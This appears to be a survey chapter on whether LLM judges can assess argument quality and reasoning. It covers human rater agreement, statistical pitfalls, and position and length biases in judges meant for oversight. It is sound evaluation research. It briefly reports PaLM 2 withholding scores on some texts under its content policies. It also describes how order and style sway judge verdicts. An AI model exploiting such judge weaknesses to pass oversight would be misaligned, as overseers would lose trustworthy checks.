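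Some of the disagreement arises because some raters mark more strictly than others. The three experts gave scores of 1, 2 and 3 for effectiveness to a text arguing for a ban on plastic water bottles except in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina. The expert who gave it 1 also marked it a point lower than the others did on several other dimensions. A strict rater and a lenient one may still rank a set of arguments in the same order. Alpha counts their different scores as disagreement, but a constant difference would not affect a correlation.

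### Can raters tell cogency from persuasiveness?

The experts' cogency ratings correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of overall quality and at 0.81 with their ratings of effectiveness. One explanation is that good arguments persuade people, as Aristotle's theory suggests. Another is that raters form a single impression of a text and base all their ratings on it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

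How Wachsmuth and colleagues calculated these figures helps to separate the explanations. They correlated each expert's cogency and effectiveness scores, then averaged the correlations over the three experts. If cogency and effectiveness went together perfectly in the arguments themselves, and each expert's errors in rating the two were independent, the correlation could be no higher than the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even with the best-pair figures, that limit is √(0.44 × 0.45), or about 0.44. Alpha is not exactly the reliability this formula requires, partly because it penalises differences in strictness, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.44 and 0.81.

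When an expert rated an argument's cogency higher or lower than the other experts did, that expert usually differed in the same direction on effectiveness. This could be a halo effect, but it could also be reasonable, since someone who accepts a disputed premise has reason to think the argument is both more cogent and more likely to persuade.

*Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) tested this more directly by comparing the experts' ratings with other people's reactions. It took 736 pairs of arguments for which crowd workers had already chosen the more convincing one, and checked whether the experts had rated that argument higher. If the experts could tell persuasiveness from cogency, their effectiveness ratings should have predicted the crowd workers' choices better than their cogency ratings did. The two did equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.59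 each. The first explanation is therefore partly right, since the crowd workers tended to prefer the arguments that the experts considered cogent, but rating effectiveness separately did not predict their choices any better.

Raters did distinguish some dimensions; clarity, for example, correlated at only 0.35 with effectiveness. Finer distinctions seem to be harder. In 16 of the pairs, crowd workers had complained that the losing argument used irrelevant reasons. Yet in these pairs, the workers' preferences matched the experts' ratings of local relevance (0.45) less closely than the experts' ratings of the author's credibility (0.80). Sixteen pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but linguists who later tried to use the scheme also had trouble distinguishing all its dimensions.

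### Comparing pairs and averaging many ratings

Asking raters which of two arguments is better avoids the problem that some raters mark more strictly than others, because even a strict rater can pick the better one. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, had five crowd workers judge each of 16,927 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same question, so that the workers' own opinions would matter less.

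If people find argument A more convincing than B and B more convincing than C, they should also find A more convincing than C. Habernal and Gurevych set aside the pairs that workers judged equal and those with the least reliable labels, which left about 400 pairs per topic. They added these to a ranking one at a time, starting with the pairs on which reliable workers agreed most. On average, 35 pairs per topic contradicted the existing ranking, far fewer than random choices would have produced. One version of the dataset is perfectly ordered because they removed these contradictory pairs from it.

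Habernal and Gurevych estimate human performance instead of reporting alpha or kappa. Using a pilot study, they took the best-ranked worker for each pair of arguments and compared that worker's choice with the estimated correct answer. The two matched 93.5% of the time. This figure is also inflated, because the same statistical model ranked the workers and estimated the correct answers from their votes.

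Comparisons also don't show whether the winning argument is good. In one pair about compulsory physical education, the first argument claimed, without a source, that 112,000 people had died so far that year from lack of physical activity. Four of the five workers preferred it to a rambling alternative, and one explained that it used statistics and made no assumptions. Workers had been instructed not to judge whether claims were true, so this was a fair answer to the question, but it shows that an argument can be convincing while being far from cogent.

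Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked an even simpler question. For each of 30,497 short arguments, ten crowd workers said whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech, whatever their own opinion. Kappa between pairs of workers averaged only 0.12. Carelessness or misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since the same workers agreed much more often about which side each argument supported, with a kappa of 0.83.

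Averaging can still produce fairly stable scores from such ratings. If two raters' scores correlate at r on average, the averages of two separate groups of k raters should correlate at

rₖ = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. As a group grows, the raters' shared reactions add up while their individual reactions partly cancel. For yes-or-no answers, kappa is close to a correlation, so r is about 0.12 here. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 between two groups of five, and Gretz and colleagues found 0.42 when they split each argument's ten ratings into two random groups of five. For two groups of ten, the formula gives about 0.58, and a correlation of 0.9 would take about 66 raters per group.

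Large differences between arguments' average scores are more trustworthy than small ones. When Gretz and colleagues showed pairs of arguments to new raters, the argument with the higher average won 66% of the time if the scores were within 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of the time if the gap was between 0.5 and 0.75. These percentages exclude pairs on which the new raters were too divided.

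Five raters may be too few for a theoretical dimension such as cogency. In the 2017 follow-up study, Wachsmuth and colleagues split ten crowd ratings of each text into two groups of five and compared each group's average with the experts' average. For cogency, alpha was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other.

Simpler instructions improved agreement. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) reduced the 15 scores to four (cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality) and turned the narrower dimensions into questions for raters to consider. On 200 of the 2017 texts, agreement between the crowd average and the experts rose from 0.27 to 0.46 for cogency and from 0.13 to 0.48 for reasonableness.

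Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, used the new instructions to build a corpus of 5,285 arguments from three kinds of website. Agreement between the average expert and crowd ratings depended heavily on the kind of text. For overall quality, alpha was 0.53 for answers on a question-and-answer site and 0.33 for restaurant reviews, but only 0.19 for posts on debate forums, which are the most like arguments in the ordinary sense. Even if a judge has been validated on one kind of text, the human ratings used to check it on another may therefore be much less reliable.

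Averaging ratings removes only the reactions that raters do not share. If most raters favour fluent writing, fluent arguments will get higher average ratings, and adding raters will make that advantage more stable. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the raters would recommend an argument, they may all find it mediocre, or they may be divided because only half of them accept one of its premises.

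### Is disagreement an error?

Romberg and colleagues argue that argument quality is "unavoidably subjective" and that several ratings of the same argument can be valid. They object to the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise around a correct score and removing it by averaging or voting. A majority vote may erase a minority's view altogether. They want researchers to publish individual ratings, describe the raters, and build models that predict how ratings are distributed. Only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets they reviewed include individual ratings, so for most of them nobody outside the original project can check whether an average hides a split between two groups of raters.

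An example from Lauscher and colleagues supports this view. A forum post defended censorship on the grounds that free speech might let people challenge "Our Leader's beliefs", and added that universal obedience would make firing squads unnecessary. Three expert raters scored the post's effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. The first rater took the post literally and found it very weak, while the second read it as irony and thought it made its point well. The average score of 2.7 matches neither reading. Lauscher and colleagues regularly discussed such cases and usually concluded that more than one opinion was defensible.

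However, some ratings are bad. Habernal and Gurevych rejected 1,161 assignments because workers had copied text, written nonsense or argued for their own opinions. The improvement from simpler instructions suggests that misunderstanding matters too. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their figures how much of the disagreement is error. They take the modest agreement among the 2017 experts as evidence of real subjectivity, since those experts had developed the taxonomy, but experts can also overlook things.

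How researchers screen out bad raters affects which disagreements remain in the data. Gretz and colleagues removed workers who failed more than 20% of hidden questions about which side an argument supported. Those questions have definite answers, so failing them is a sign of inattention. But they also gave less weight to workers who agreed less with others about quality, which can penalise thoughtful workers with unusual standpoints as well as careless ones. Romberg and colleagues criticise three datasets whose creators excluded raters for disagreeing with their peers.

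Discussion among the raters can help to show whether a disagreement comes from an error or a difference in standpoint. If one rater points out a contradiction and the other says "I missed that", the disagreement came from an error. If both understand each other's reasons and keep their scores, it probably reflects different values, background beliefs or readings of the text. Repeated ratings would also help, because someone who scores the same argument differently a week later is not expressing a settled standpoint.

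Keeping raters' disagreements seems most justified when they are judging effectiveness, which by definition depends on the audience. There is also a strong case for it when they are judging whether contested premises are acceptable. The case is much weaker when they disagree about whether a conclusion follows from premises they both accept, because one of them has often made a mistake.

### Agreement on proofs and reasoning steps

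People agree more about whether mathematical proofs are correct, where there is more often a right answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 former olympiad contestants and national finalists marked 5,062 language-model proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two markers, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Of all the proofs, 43% were correct. If the share was the same among those with two markers, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80, compared with 0.12 for Gretz and colleagues' question about speeches.

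When the markers disagreed, a coordinator looked for the cause and usually found that one marker had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have helped. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes the same pattern in student work, where graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 87% of ratings of solution quality. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers separately and then reconciled every disagreement. Ratings of the censorship post would have been harder to reconcile, because neither rater had missed anything the other could point to.

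Agreement falls when markers have to award partial credit. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had two experts score 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7, most of them with deliberately inserted errors. The experts gave the same score only 58% of the time, but were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Kappa was 0.76 when larger differences counted more heavily. *GTBench* (2026) reports kappas between 0.48 and 0.77 for experts marking graduate-level proofs about graphs. Those experts disagreed partly because they drew the boundaries for partial credit differently.

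*IMProofBench* (2025) measured agreement on research-level mathematics using 144 comparisons between people who had marked the same answer. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. The second figure is low, since two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree at least half the time. The researchers expect their usual markers to do better, because they know their own questions better than the extra markers in this exercise did. The lower agreement on logic still matters, because automatic judges used for oversight often have to assess logic.

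Researchers can also study agreement by asking people to find errors in individual steps. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people marked errors in puzzle solutions and agreed with one another 89% to 93% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance, which could account for much of the agreement if most steps had no error.

Clear rules prevent some disagreements. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators to mark the earliest false step, even if a later one did more damage. In their example, step 2 of a solution uses a fall height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and step 7 contains a separate error that determines the numerical answer. An expert might reasonably call step 7 the important mistake, but under the rule the correct label is step 2. The rule makes the labels more consistent, but a judge that picks out a later, decisive error will be marked wrong.

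*ProcessBench* (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step in each solution. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more were added if they disagreed. Harder problems usually needed more experts. The benchmark excludes solutions on which the experts still disagreed, as well as those in which they found no error but the final answer didn't match the answer key, since they must have missed something. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they also remove many of the cases on which a judge would be most likely to fail.

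### What a judge's scores can be compared with

For contested arguments, the best available standard is usually the average rating of many people from a stated population. The choice of population matters. Romberg and colleagues found that a model that perfectly reproduced the 2017 experts' average ratings of overall quality would differ from the students' average ratings by a mean of 0.69 points on a 1-to-3 scale. A developer who reports that a judge matches human ratings of argument quality therefore has to say whose ratings they are.

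Even when people agree little with each other, a judge can agree with them much more closely. In Gretz and colleagues' study, workers' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.12. By the same reasoning as the Spearman–Brown formula, a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a very large crowd would correlate with a single worker at about √0.12, or 0.35, and with the average of ten workers at about 0.76. It would agree with workers better than they agree with each other only because it lacks their individual quirks, and it would still share any bias common to the crowd.

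An average rating is also a poor summary when raters have different standpoints. An overseer might learn more from a judge that estimated that about four in ten readers would reject an argument's second premise and explained why. Researchers could test this against the distribution of individual ratings if they had kept those ratings.

Where truth can be checked, agreement between people sets no limit on accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate each marker's error rate, p, from the 90.4% agreement. Two markers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent

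0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p of about 5%. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with each marker about 95% of the time, which is more often than the markers agree with each other. It would also appear to be wrong about 5% of the time, although every one of those apparent errors would be the marker's.

The estimate depends on the markers' errors being independent. If most people miss some subtle flaws, two markers will often make the same mistake and agree, and the true error rate will be above 5%. The markers in this project may also have shared errors because, after the first few hundred proofs, they saw a list of potential problems written by a language model, o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the markers agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts once they had the lists, which is reassuring but does not rule out smaller effects.

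To find out whether a judge is better than its human markers, researchers therefore have to re-examine the cases where the two differ or find a standard that does not come from the markers. For example, experimenters can insert an error themselves, or a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. These methods can help with the parts of an argument that have definite answers, such as whether a quotation is accurate or whether a calculation supports the claim made from it. They don't help much when the dispute is over a premise, as in an argument about the death penalty.

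## Comparing automatic ratings with human ratings

Researchers often test automatic assessors against human ratings of arguments, and did so before large language models could follow a rating instruction. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' scores for the 304 debate-website texts from the 2017 study. The model's only information about an argument came from measurable features such as word choice, spelling errors, pronouns and length. They trained it on 15 topics and tested it on the sixteenth, repeating this for each topic, so that the training data never included arguments on the test topic.

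Giving every text the average cogency score would have produced an error of 0.44 points against the experts' average, on a scale from 1 to 3. The model's error was 0.37 with all eight kinds of features, and also 0.37 with length features alone (counts of characters, words, sentences and so on, and the ratios between them). For overall quality, its error was slightly lower with length features alone (0.36) than with all the features (0.37).

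An assessor that predicts cogency from length does not measure cogency. Padding an argument with repetition would probably raise its score without making the premises support the conclusion any better. The predictions work only while experts happen to rate longer arguments more highly, so the assessor lacks validity even though its error is lower than the baseline's.

The experts may have rated longer texts more highly because writers need space to give several premises, which would make length a fair sign that an argument has more support. Consistent with this, the largest improvement over the baseline was for local sufficiency, where the error fell from 0.39 to 0.30. The experts may also have given credit for length itself. Wachsmuth and Werner accept that quality may require some words, but say that the pattern raises doubts about whether the experts' scores are valid. Removing the length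 features did not help to settle the matter. The error for cogency stayed at 0.36, perhaps because other features, such as the words and pronouns in a text, also vary with its length.

The same experiment shows that matching a human expert can be weak evidence of a machine's ability to assess reasoning. On global sufficiency, the statistical model's error against the experts' majority scores was 0.21, lower than that of two of the three experts (0.29 and 0.24), even though each expert had helped to determine the majority. But 231 of the 304 texts had the lowest possible score on this dimension, so giving every text that score without reading it would have produced an error of about 0.24.

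### Consistency with itself, agreement with people

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rate the same texts from 1 to 3 on each of the 15 dimensions, repeating every request at least three times. The prompts contained either the definitions written for experts or a simplified version, and some also asked the model to explain its score. For all dimensions combined, Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model and prompt ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with 0.40 between the human experts.

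Mirzakhmedova and colleagues present this as evidence that the models are more consistent than people, but they compared one model's agreement with itself to the agreement among three different people. The human equivalent of a model's agreement with itself would be one expert's agreement with their own ratings of the same texts a week later. A closer equivalent of the agreement among three people is the agreement between the two models, which was between 0.38 and 0.67 depending on the prompts.

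The models' scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. PaLM 2's agreement with itself fell from 0.98 to 0.78 when the expert prompt also asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 gave mostly middling scores with the expert definitions and more high scores with the simplified ones. PaLM 2 gave no score in about 23% of cases, mainly because its content policies blocked texts on subjects such as pornography, so its results cover a somewhat different set of arguments.

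To compare the models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only the arguments that all the experts, or all the students in a second group of raters, had scored the same. For the experts' cogency scores, this left 122 of the 304. The restriction is reasonable because a judge cannot match three people who contradict one another. But it also makes the test easier, because arguments on which everyone agrees are more likely to be plainly good or plainly bad. A judge's success on these arguments is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the other 182, which an overseer could not set aside.

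Agreement between automatic and human ratings still varied widely on these easier texts. For credibility, alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.62 depending on the model, the prompt and the group of raters. The highest alpha was 0.71, which PaLM 2 reached on both appropriateness and global relevance. The experts had been unanimous about only 53 texts for appropriateness and 66 for global relevance.

GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on both local and global sufficiency, with alpha below zero. Alpha can be negative even when a judge ranks arguments exactly as experts do, if the judge's scores are consistently too high. Suppose experts give nine arguments a 1 and a tenth a 2, while a judge gives the first nine a 2 and the tenth a 3. Alpha is then about −0.40 (counting the distances between scores). Something similar may have happened here, since GPT-3.5 favoured middling scores and the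 experts gave most texts the lowest score for global sufficiency. Scoring sufficiency too generously is still a serious fault for oversight, since it lets through answers that the reasoning does not establish.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using models as extra raters, because adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. But the intermediate figures suggest that alpha rose because the PaLM 2 ratings largely agreed with one another. Adding a single PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37, so that rating agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed among themselves. Alpha rose above 0.40 only with the third PaLM 2 rating. Adding copies of one rater will eventually raise agreement in any group, whether or not that rater is right.

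### From comparisons to a ranking

Asking a judge only to choose the better of two arguments prevents it from rating both too generously. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 models with publicly downloadable weights this way, using 1,271 short arguments about 20 topics. Crowd workers had already made 13,952 comparisons, choosing the better argument or a tie separately for logical quality (cogency), rhetorical quality (effectiveness) and dialectical quality (reasonableness).

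Ocampo and colleagues turned both the workers' choices and the models' choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating strength from contests. It gives each argument a positive number γ (gamma) for its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Suppose people compare arguments A and B eight times and prefer A six times. The best-fitting strengths have a ratio of three to one, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Only the ratio matters. If B is twice as strong as a third argument, C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat it six times out of seven, even if nobody has compared them. The model can therefore rank all the arguments on a topic from a fraction of the possible comparisons, provided a single scale of strength describes them. Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as one win for each argument.

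The best judge was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with three example comparisons from the same topic in its prompt. The correlation between its ranking and the human ranking, averaged over the three dimensions, was between 0.327 and 0.477, depending on the coefficient used. Its individual choices matched the workers' 53% of the time, and Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate agreement.

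The reported kappa of 0.493 is too high for the usual definition. Cohen's formula gives zero for a judge that never varies its answer, but in the same results a procedure that always answers "A" has a kappa of 0.44 for logical quality, and random answers have one of 0.29. With 53% agreement, a kappa of 0.493 would require chance agreement of only about 7%. The published counts of each answer put chance agreement on logical quality at about 42%, which makes Cohen's kappa (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.19. This problem does not affect the correlations between the rankings, which are better evidence that the model captured part of what the workers were responding to.

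Some models chose mainly by the order of the arguments. Without examples in its prompt, Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model chose argument B in about 90% of the logical comparisons, while workers chose B in 41%. Its ranking was essentially unrelated to the human one. With examples, the same model gave the same answer in all three runs in only 35% of comparisons. Ocampo and colleagues call the models stable because at most 7.75% of comparisons received three different answers over three runs, but this measure leaves out comparisons in which only two of the answers agreed.

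The best judge's results were almost identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The three may be equally hard to assess, as Ocampo and colleagues conclude. Alternatively, the model may have formed one general impression and used it for all three, as the experts in the 2017 study may have done. The prompts did not tell the models to ignore the other dimensions, and Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that rhetoric may have influenced the verdicts on logic.

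Only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell how good 53% agreement is. If people would prefer A to B 75% of the time, a perfect judge would always choose A and still disagree with a quarter of the individual workers. If the two arguments were nearly equal in quality, it would disagree with about half. Measuring the highest agreement a judge could reach requires a second worker's judgment on at least some of the pairs. The human ranking is less noisy than any single choice because each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons per dimension, but the remaining noise still limits how closely an automatic ranking could match it. Researchers could estimate this limit by splitting the human comparisons into two random halves, ranking the arguments from each half, and correlating the two rankings.

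### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used a collection with many more ratings per text. The collection contains 631 debate speeches, averaging about 600 words. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems, including the 2019 language model GPT-2, produced the rest.

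One study tested 23 language models as judges in two ways. In one test, a model replaced one member of each pair of human raters, and the study checked whether agreement fell. Some models agreed with the remaining rater as closely as the people they replaced had, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B agreed more closely. Exceeding human agreement is a modest achievement, since a judge can do it just by lacking the quirks of individual raters.

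The other measure was how closely a model's ranking of the speeches matched the ranking based on the average of all 15 ratings. The two measures sometimes disagreed. A small version of Llama 3.1 had higher pairwise agreement than a version almost nine times its size, but ranked the speeches less well. Sternlicht and colleagues attribute this to how the stronger models used the scale. Qwen-72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, much as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters. A developer who used such a judge to estimate one system's improvement over another could greatly overstate it.

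Ranking these speeches well may also be easier than it looks. The collection mixes expert speeches with speeches made by automatically joining arguments and the output of a weak language model, so a judge could rank them fairly well just by recognising which kind it was reading. Ranking only the 152 expert speeches would be a harder test of whether it can assess an argument.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five of the top judges they tested on these speeches rated them above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unknown whether the judges were right. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that a difference in style may have contributed to the higher ratings, since the human speeches were transcripts of spoken recordings, while GPT-4.1's had tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. The judges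 had matched human opinion on speeches from 2021 or earlier, but they might not match it on a kind of speech that none of the human raters had seen.

### Judging research proposals

More recent tests have used stronger models to judge research proposals. A proposal is a kind of argument, since it gives reasons to think that a question matters and that a method will answer it. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference. They labelled each proposal with reviewers' soundness scores, which should separate its method from its general appeal better than an overall rating would.

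*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested leading models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them. Each proposal was scored by four of the researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, and counting only preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals to differ by at least two points on their five-point scale, and limited how often any one proposal appeared. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another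 researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. This estimate provides the human limit that was missing from Ocampo and colleagues' data, but it comes from sampling scores for each proposal separately, which usually meant combining different people's scores. On the 50 pairs of proposals for which another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If 19 judges chose independently and at random, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's result is probably not pure luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and it also improved with longer reasoning when it scored one proposal at a time. But the evidence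 that any of these models shares the researchers' judgement is weak. The other 18 scored close enough to 50% for chance to explain their results, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models, which could not search the web. The schedule in the paper supports the ten-minute estimate. Quick impressions from experienced people can still be useful, but a model that studied a proposal carefully and disagreed with them might be right, and this test would count it as wrong.

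Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. They averaged the results from the two orders before scoring the models. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position, but it cannot make up for a model's failure to judge the proposals themselves.

### Chance, order and length in 21 judges

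Norman and colleagues measured these problems in a larger group of 21 judges, including leading models released up to April 2026, using about 541,000 verdicts across three collections. On MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 chatbot-answer comparisons labelled by human experts, every judge's raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

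Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. Correcting for chance would turn 84.9% raw agreement into a kappa of about 0.77 with three equally common labels, or about 0.70 with two. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues left out the pairs that people had called ties when calculating raw agreement, but apparently included them when calculating kappa. If so, a judge that picks a winner where people saw a tie lowers its kappa but not its raw agreement. Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, but both figures should cover the same comparisons.

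A judge's agreement with human preferences also poorly predicted whether it could recognise a correct answer. JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively better, for example because its mathematics or code is right. Kappa for the 21 judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The same model agreed best with crowd workers in Ocampo and colleagues' study, and Sternlicht and colleagues counted it among their capable judges of debate speeches.

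Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Its lower score on MT-Bench may be due more to the human labels than to the judge, since people's preferences between chatbot answers vary, unlike correct answers.

The judges' preferences for one position ranged from negligible to large. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first response almost exactly half the time (within 0.2 percentage points), while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same company, deviated from half by 12.5 points. Like Qwen 3 8B, the consistent but biased judge described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash had very high test–retest reliability (0.988).

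The average can also hide order effects. MiniMax M2.7 chose the first position within 2 percentage points of half the time, but reversing the order changed 18.1% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, so it must have switched towards each position about equally often. Some of these changes were probably random, since M2.7 was also one of the less consistent judges, but the small average bias would make its individual verdicts seem more trustworthy than they are.

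The order of the answers affected verdicts most when weaker judges assessed harder questions. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench when the order was reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 3.8% and 2.2%, respectively. This may be because position decides the verdict when a judge cannot tell which answer is better. Such cases would be common in oversight if the supervised model were much more capable than the judge.

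In this audit, the difference in length between answers barely correlated with the verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Earlier studies had found much larger effects of style and length, so the newer result suggests that verbosity bias, the preference for longer text, has become a smaller problem. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. A correlation can also be close to zero because two effects cancel, for instance if a judge favours longer answers but the better answers in the collection tend to be shorter. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to lengthen an answer without improving it and see whether the verdict changed.

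The judges in all these comparisons used little or no extended reasoning, because Norman and colleagues switched it off or limited it where they could. Fable 5's improvement on the research proposals suggests that extended reasoning can help a good deal, although the other four models that Baig and colleagues tested this way did not improve consistently.

### What to make of agreement

In their 2024 paper on instruction-following models, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues expect instructions to make automatic assessment much more reliable, because they remove some of the ambiguity that leads human raters to disagree. The model can be told which theory of quality to apply, who the audience is and what the argument is for. Earlier systems learned to imitate the ratings in one dataset and could pick up accidental patterns such as length.

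Ocampo and colleagues included a small test of this idea in their experiment. Instead of simply asking the model which argument was logically stronger, one version of the prompt had questions about acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. The correlation between the model's ranking and the human one rose slightly for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.44 to 0.47, but fell from 0.26 to 0.06 for a much smaller Llama model. The prompt gave only a sentence or two on each criterion, and the workers who supplied the human judgments may not have applied the criteria in the same way. The idea remains reasonable because stronger models with fuller instructions might do better, but these results do not yet support it.

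Chehbouni and colleagues are more doubtful. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, they argue that developers have adopted LLM judges faster than anyone has established what the judges measure. They question the assumption, among others, that a model can stand in for human judgement, because the human ratings used to check it are often inconsistent and poorly defined. For example, an LLM judge that perfectly reproduced the 2017 ratings would also have reproduced whatever credit the experts gave to length.

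This objection applies however high the agreement is. If people's ratings of a set of arguments correlated with length at 0.6, a program that only counted words would achieve the same correlation, which is higher than any that Ocampo and colleagues found for language models. A judge that assessed premises carefully but ignored length might score lower, so we can't tell the two kinds of judge apart from the correlation alone.

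Disagreement between automatic and human ratings is also ambiguous. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 *TASTE* pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall agreement rate of 60% come from the same set-up, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A judge that could not tell good proposals from bad ones would agree on about half of them on average.

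Baig and colleagues found a likely reason by reading the models' explanations. The models favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they had been given the human researchers' instructions, which said not to concentrate on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the models' apparent lack of judgement therefore came from using different criteria from the human researchers, which the agreement rate alone could not have shown.

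## Tests on reasoning whose errors are known

When models and researchers disagreed about research proposals, nobody could show whose verdicts were better. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving a judge reasoning with an error at a known step and asking it to find the error. For example, if the third step of a proof divides by zero, a judge is wrong to approve that step, regardless of what others think of the proof.

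Some experimenters collect solutions written by models and pay experts to label the errors. These are the errors a judge will meet in practice, but the labels depend on the experts, who overlook some errors even in mathematics. Others plant an error in correct reasoning, so they know where it is, but a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Ospanov and colleagues started with official proofs of olympiad problems, chose a target mark, and spoiled the parts of the proof for which the marking scheme awards points. Two experts then graded the damaged proofs. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks as closely as the two experts agreed with each other.

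### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(x + 6) = x, and a model writes:

1. Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x².
2. Rearranging and factorising gives (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0.
3. Any solution is therefore either 3 or −2.
4. Both of these numbers solve the original equation.
5. The sum of the solutions is 3 + (−2) = 1.

Step 4 is false. Putting −2 into the equation gives √4 on the left, which is 2, not −2. The only solution is 3, so the sum is also 3.

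A judge might correctly reject this solution, but only because it wrongly calculates that step 2 should read (x + 3)(x − 2) = 0. A second judge might identify step 4 as the error but claim that −2 would put a negative number under the root sign, although −2 + 6 is 4. A competent judge would point out that √4 is not −2. All three get full marks on a test that records only whether they reject the solution. Asking for the first wrong step exposes the first judge, but exposing the second requires reading its reason.

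A judge's reason for rejecting a solution matters because the judge will use it again. The judge that misread the factorisation in step 2 would also reject a corrected version of the solution, since that step would be unchanged. A model that used this judge's comments to repair its work would change the wrong step.

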